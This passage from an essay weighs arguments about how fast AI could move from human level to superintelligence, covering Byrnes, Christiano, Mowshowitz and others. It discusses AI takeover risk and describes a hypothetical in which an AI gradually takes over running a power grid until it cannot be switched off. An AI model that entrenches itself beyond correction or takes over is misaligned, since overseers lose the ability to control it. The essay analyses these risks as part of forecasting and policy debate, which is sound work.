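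In the post, Sacks also raises a worry that many doomers share, that corporations and the state could ally to censor and control people. He thought this was the most likely AI dystopia, and he liked having five strong American companies because they make it harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) includes ways of concentrating power among the challenges of rapid progress, alongside takeover by AI. Having five companies offers some protection against domination by one, but much less against a fault that all five models share or a race that none of the companies can leave.

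### How safety advocates blur the same distinctions

Some safety advocates have also been vague about how fast they expect AI to improve. Cannell quotes Rob Bensinger's claim that an AGI capable of science and engineering would probably far outperform human intelligence "immediately (or very quickly)". An immediate jump would leave no time to correct anything, but "very quickly" could mean a year. The review that alarmed White House officials were considering in May 2026 was shorter than that.

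Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, write that human-level AI is "likely to quickly result in" superintelligence. They cite the board game Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. One system, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and made most of its progress in three days. "Quickly" could therefore mean a year or days, depending on the example.

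Go may not be a good guide to either. Cannell notes that a tiny program can predict everything that happens on a Go board, and that Go systems got better than people by playing far more games than any person could. An AI learning to run a hospital can't get five million rounds of practice in a weekend by playing against itself.

Others treat a fast takeoff as a simple consequence of self-improvement. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the safety advocate Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that once AI can take over AI research, "you quickly end up with" an AI that beats the top experts at everything. He may be right, but self-improvement alone doesn't settle how fast takeoff will be. He is much more careful about timelines in the same post, where he lists six events that people's timelines may refer to, including the first AI with a particular ability, the point after which people can no longer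 change course, and the death of everyone.

Olle Häggström uses the word "timelines" more loosely. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) discusses the possibility that OpenAI and Anthropic are about to start an intelligence explosion, which could lead AIs to overthrow the US government within 6 to 12 months. This is mostly a forecast about takeoff. A reader who sees only the headline might think that AGI had moved closer, when the more alarming news was about what could follow it. The loose usage is partly excusable, because earlier AGI and a faster takeoff both bring the danger nearer. Cotra deliberately describes disagreements about takeoff as disagreements about timelines, though she explains which timelines she means.

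This vagueness makes safety advocates easier to dismiss, though it doesn't make the danger less real. If they say "quickly" and an accelerationist hears "in days", every week without a takeoff looks like evidence that they were wrong.

### Byrnes's defence of a sudden takeoff

Few safety researchers still defend the strong version of foom. Steven Byrnes, who comes closer than most to defending it, estimated in 2025 that more than 95% of people working on AI safety think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He complained that most of his colleagues consider a sudden takeoff anywhere from extraordinarily unlikely to already disproved. If he is right, Sacks refuted a view that most doomers had already abandoned.

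Byrnes expects language models to stall before they reach superintelligence. He thinks the human brain proves that a fairly simple and much better way of learning exists, though nobody yet knows how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does it. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a small genome. With that one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah.

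He expects that once somebody finds out how to build AGI, it will run on about one gaming graphics card, and even learn everything it needs on that card. The world's data centres would then hold far more computing power than an AGI needs. A small group could go from an unimpressive system to a superintelligence before any government noticed. He doesn't think this requires the AI to improve itself, so he defends a sudden jump without the feedback loop that most people mean by foom.

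Byrnes's case has obvious weaknesses. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without finding the simple method, and there may not be one. One reader pointed out that people expect AGI soon only because language models have done so well. If those models stall, there is little reason to expect something much better in the next five or ten years. Byrnes's takeoff would then resemble the late explosion, with a long wait and almost no warning. Another reader replied that the wait might be shorter, because experiments on the scale of a human lifetime of learning have recently become cheap. Progress in 2026, when a language model solved a Millennium Prize problem, also makes a stall look less likely than when Byrnes was writing.

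Sacks's evidence barely affects this view, because if language models are not what will become superintelligent, it hardly matters which company has the best one. That makes the view hard to test, as Christiano complained in a 2023 exchange with Byrnes. He proposed a rough test based on how much money AI earns before takeoff. Suppose that people who expect a fast takeoff think the figure could be anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold step equally likely. Once AI earns $1 billion a year without a takeoff, a third of that range is ruled out, and the odds should shift towards a gradual takeoff by a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion, two-thirds of the range is ruled out, and the factor is 3.

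Byrnes replied that his view made no such prediction. He compared it to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict how fast a radioactive substance decays, and this isn't a flaw in the law. His reply is fair up to a point, but he does predict that language models will stop short of transforming the world, and each increase in their usefulness leaves less room for him to be right.

The evidence about jumps has not all favoured Christiano either. In 2021 he gave AI less than a 4% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI models reached that standard in 2025, so Yudkowsky's forecast was better on that question. A surprising result in a mathematics competition is not close to foom, but it should worry anyone who expects trends to give plenty of warning.

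In his exchange with Christiano, Byrnes also said he expected less than two years between when it is common knowledge how AGI can work and when AGI transforms everything, though he wasn't sure whether that counted as a fast takeoff. Two years is far too short for most legislation, but long enough for a 90-day wait to be useful.

### The takeoffs in between

Most serious forecasts fall between foom and an ordinary future. In 2023, Davidson gave about a 70% chance to a takeoff lasting between three months and ten years, and only 10% to a faster one. Foom would take days or hours, so an accelerationist who has refuted it has ruled out only part of that 10%. Verdon did something similar when he rejected a sudden jump at human level and then argued that people could let the system adapt.

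Within this range, the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Jane Street, the trading firm where Hanson and Yudkowsky debated foom in person in 2011, planned a new panel on the question for October 2026. A sponsor's note in Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, listed Kokotajlo and Erdil among the panelists. When those two debated on Patel's podcast a month later, neither dismissed an early intelligence explosion. Patel reports that they also agreed the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need China's help with a global treaty on superintelligence.

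A catastrophe doesn't need a fast takeoff, either. Astral Codex Ten points out that a gradual takeoff gives people time to test weaker AIs and bring governments on board, but also leaves the outcome to competition between many companies and countries, with nobody in overall control. For example, an electricity company might let AI run part of its grid and, because the AI does well, give it a little more to do each year. After fifteen years, the engineers who could run the grid by hand would have retired, and the company couldn't switch the AI off without cutting power to the city. The AI's capability would never have jumped, and every step would have looked easy to reverse when the company took it. If the same thing happened in banks, armies and ministries, people might lose control without anybody being able to say when it happened.

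MacAskill and Moorhouse add highly destructive technologies to the list of challenges, along with ways one group could lock in its values for a very long time. They imagine a century of progress in a decade. That is a slow takeoff by most people's definitions, but parliaments would have to deal with something like the changes from 1926 to 2026 in two or three terms.

### A gradualist who is alarmed

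Christiano is the best evidence that someone can reject foom and still be worried about AI. For years he was the leading defender of a gradual takeoff in the dispute with Yudkowsky that gave "slow takeoff" its confusing name. He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026, speaking as a private citizen, he told Patel (2026) in *Paul Christiano* that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if AI companies don't slow down. He thought the risk that AIs would take over or disempower people in that year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if the companies pressed ahead without precautions.

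If superintelligence arrived that soon, the takeoff would almost certainly fail Christiano's economic test for a slow one, because there would be no time for the four-year doubling. But he worries that companies are automating AI research step by step, which could rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of the labour that goes into it. His reasoning doesn't depend on a jump or a secret discovery. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the dates, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

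In his commentary, Mowshowitz divides the long debate over AI progress into people who expected fast progress and people who thought it would be slow or had already slowed. Christiano doesn't fit either group well. The word "smooth" can mislead as much as "slow" did. Christiano told Patel there was very little chance that the transition would look smooth, but he meant how people would experience it, not the shape of a curve.

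His main proposal is that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, though he admits that few people agree. Constantin reports his claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He reasons that if a company discovered its AI was becoming dangerous and slowed down, a rival country could steal its methods and carry on.

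An accelerationist could object that a pause would give China the lead. Christiano answers that the lead is not worth much with such weak security, because China can take whatever the American companies discover. This is a good argument for better security, and Sacks could accept it. It is a weaker argument for a pause, since the companies could improve their security and algorithms at the same time.

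They might not finish in time, though. Christiano thinks the repair would take at least several months and possibly six to twelve. If it took a year, his forecast implies only about a two-in-three chance of finishing before superintelligence arrives, so he wants work on algorithms to stop in the meantime.
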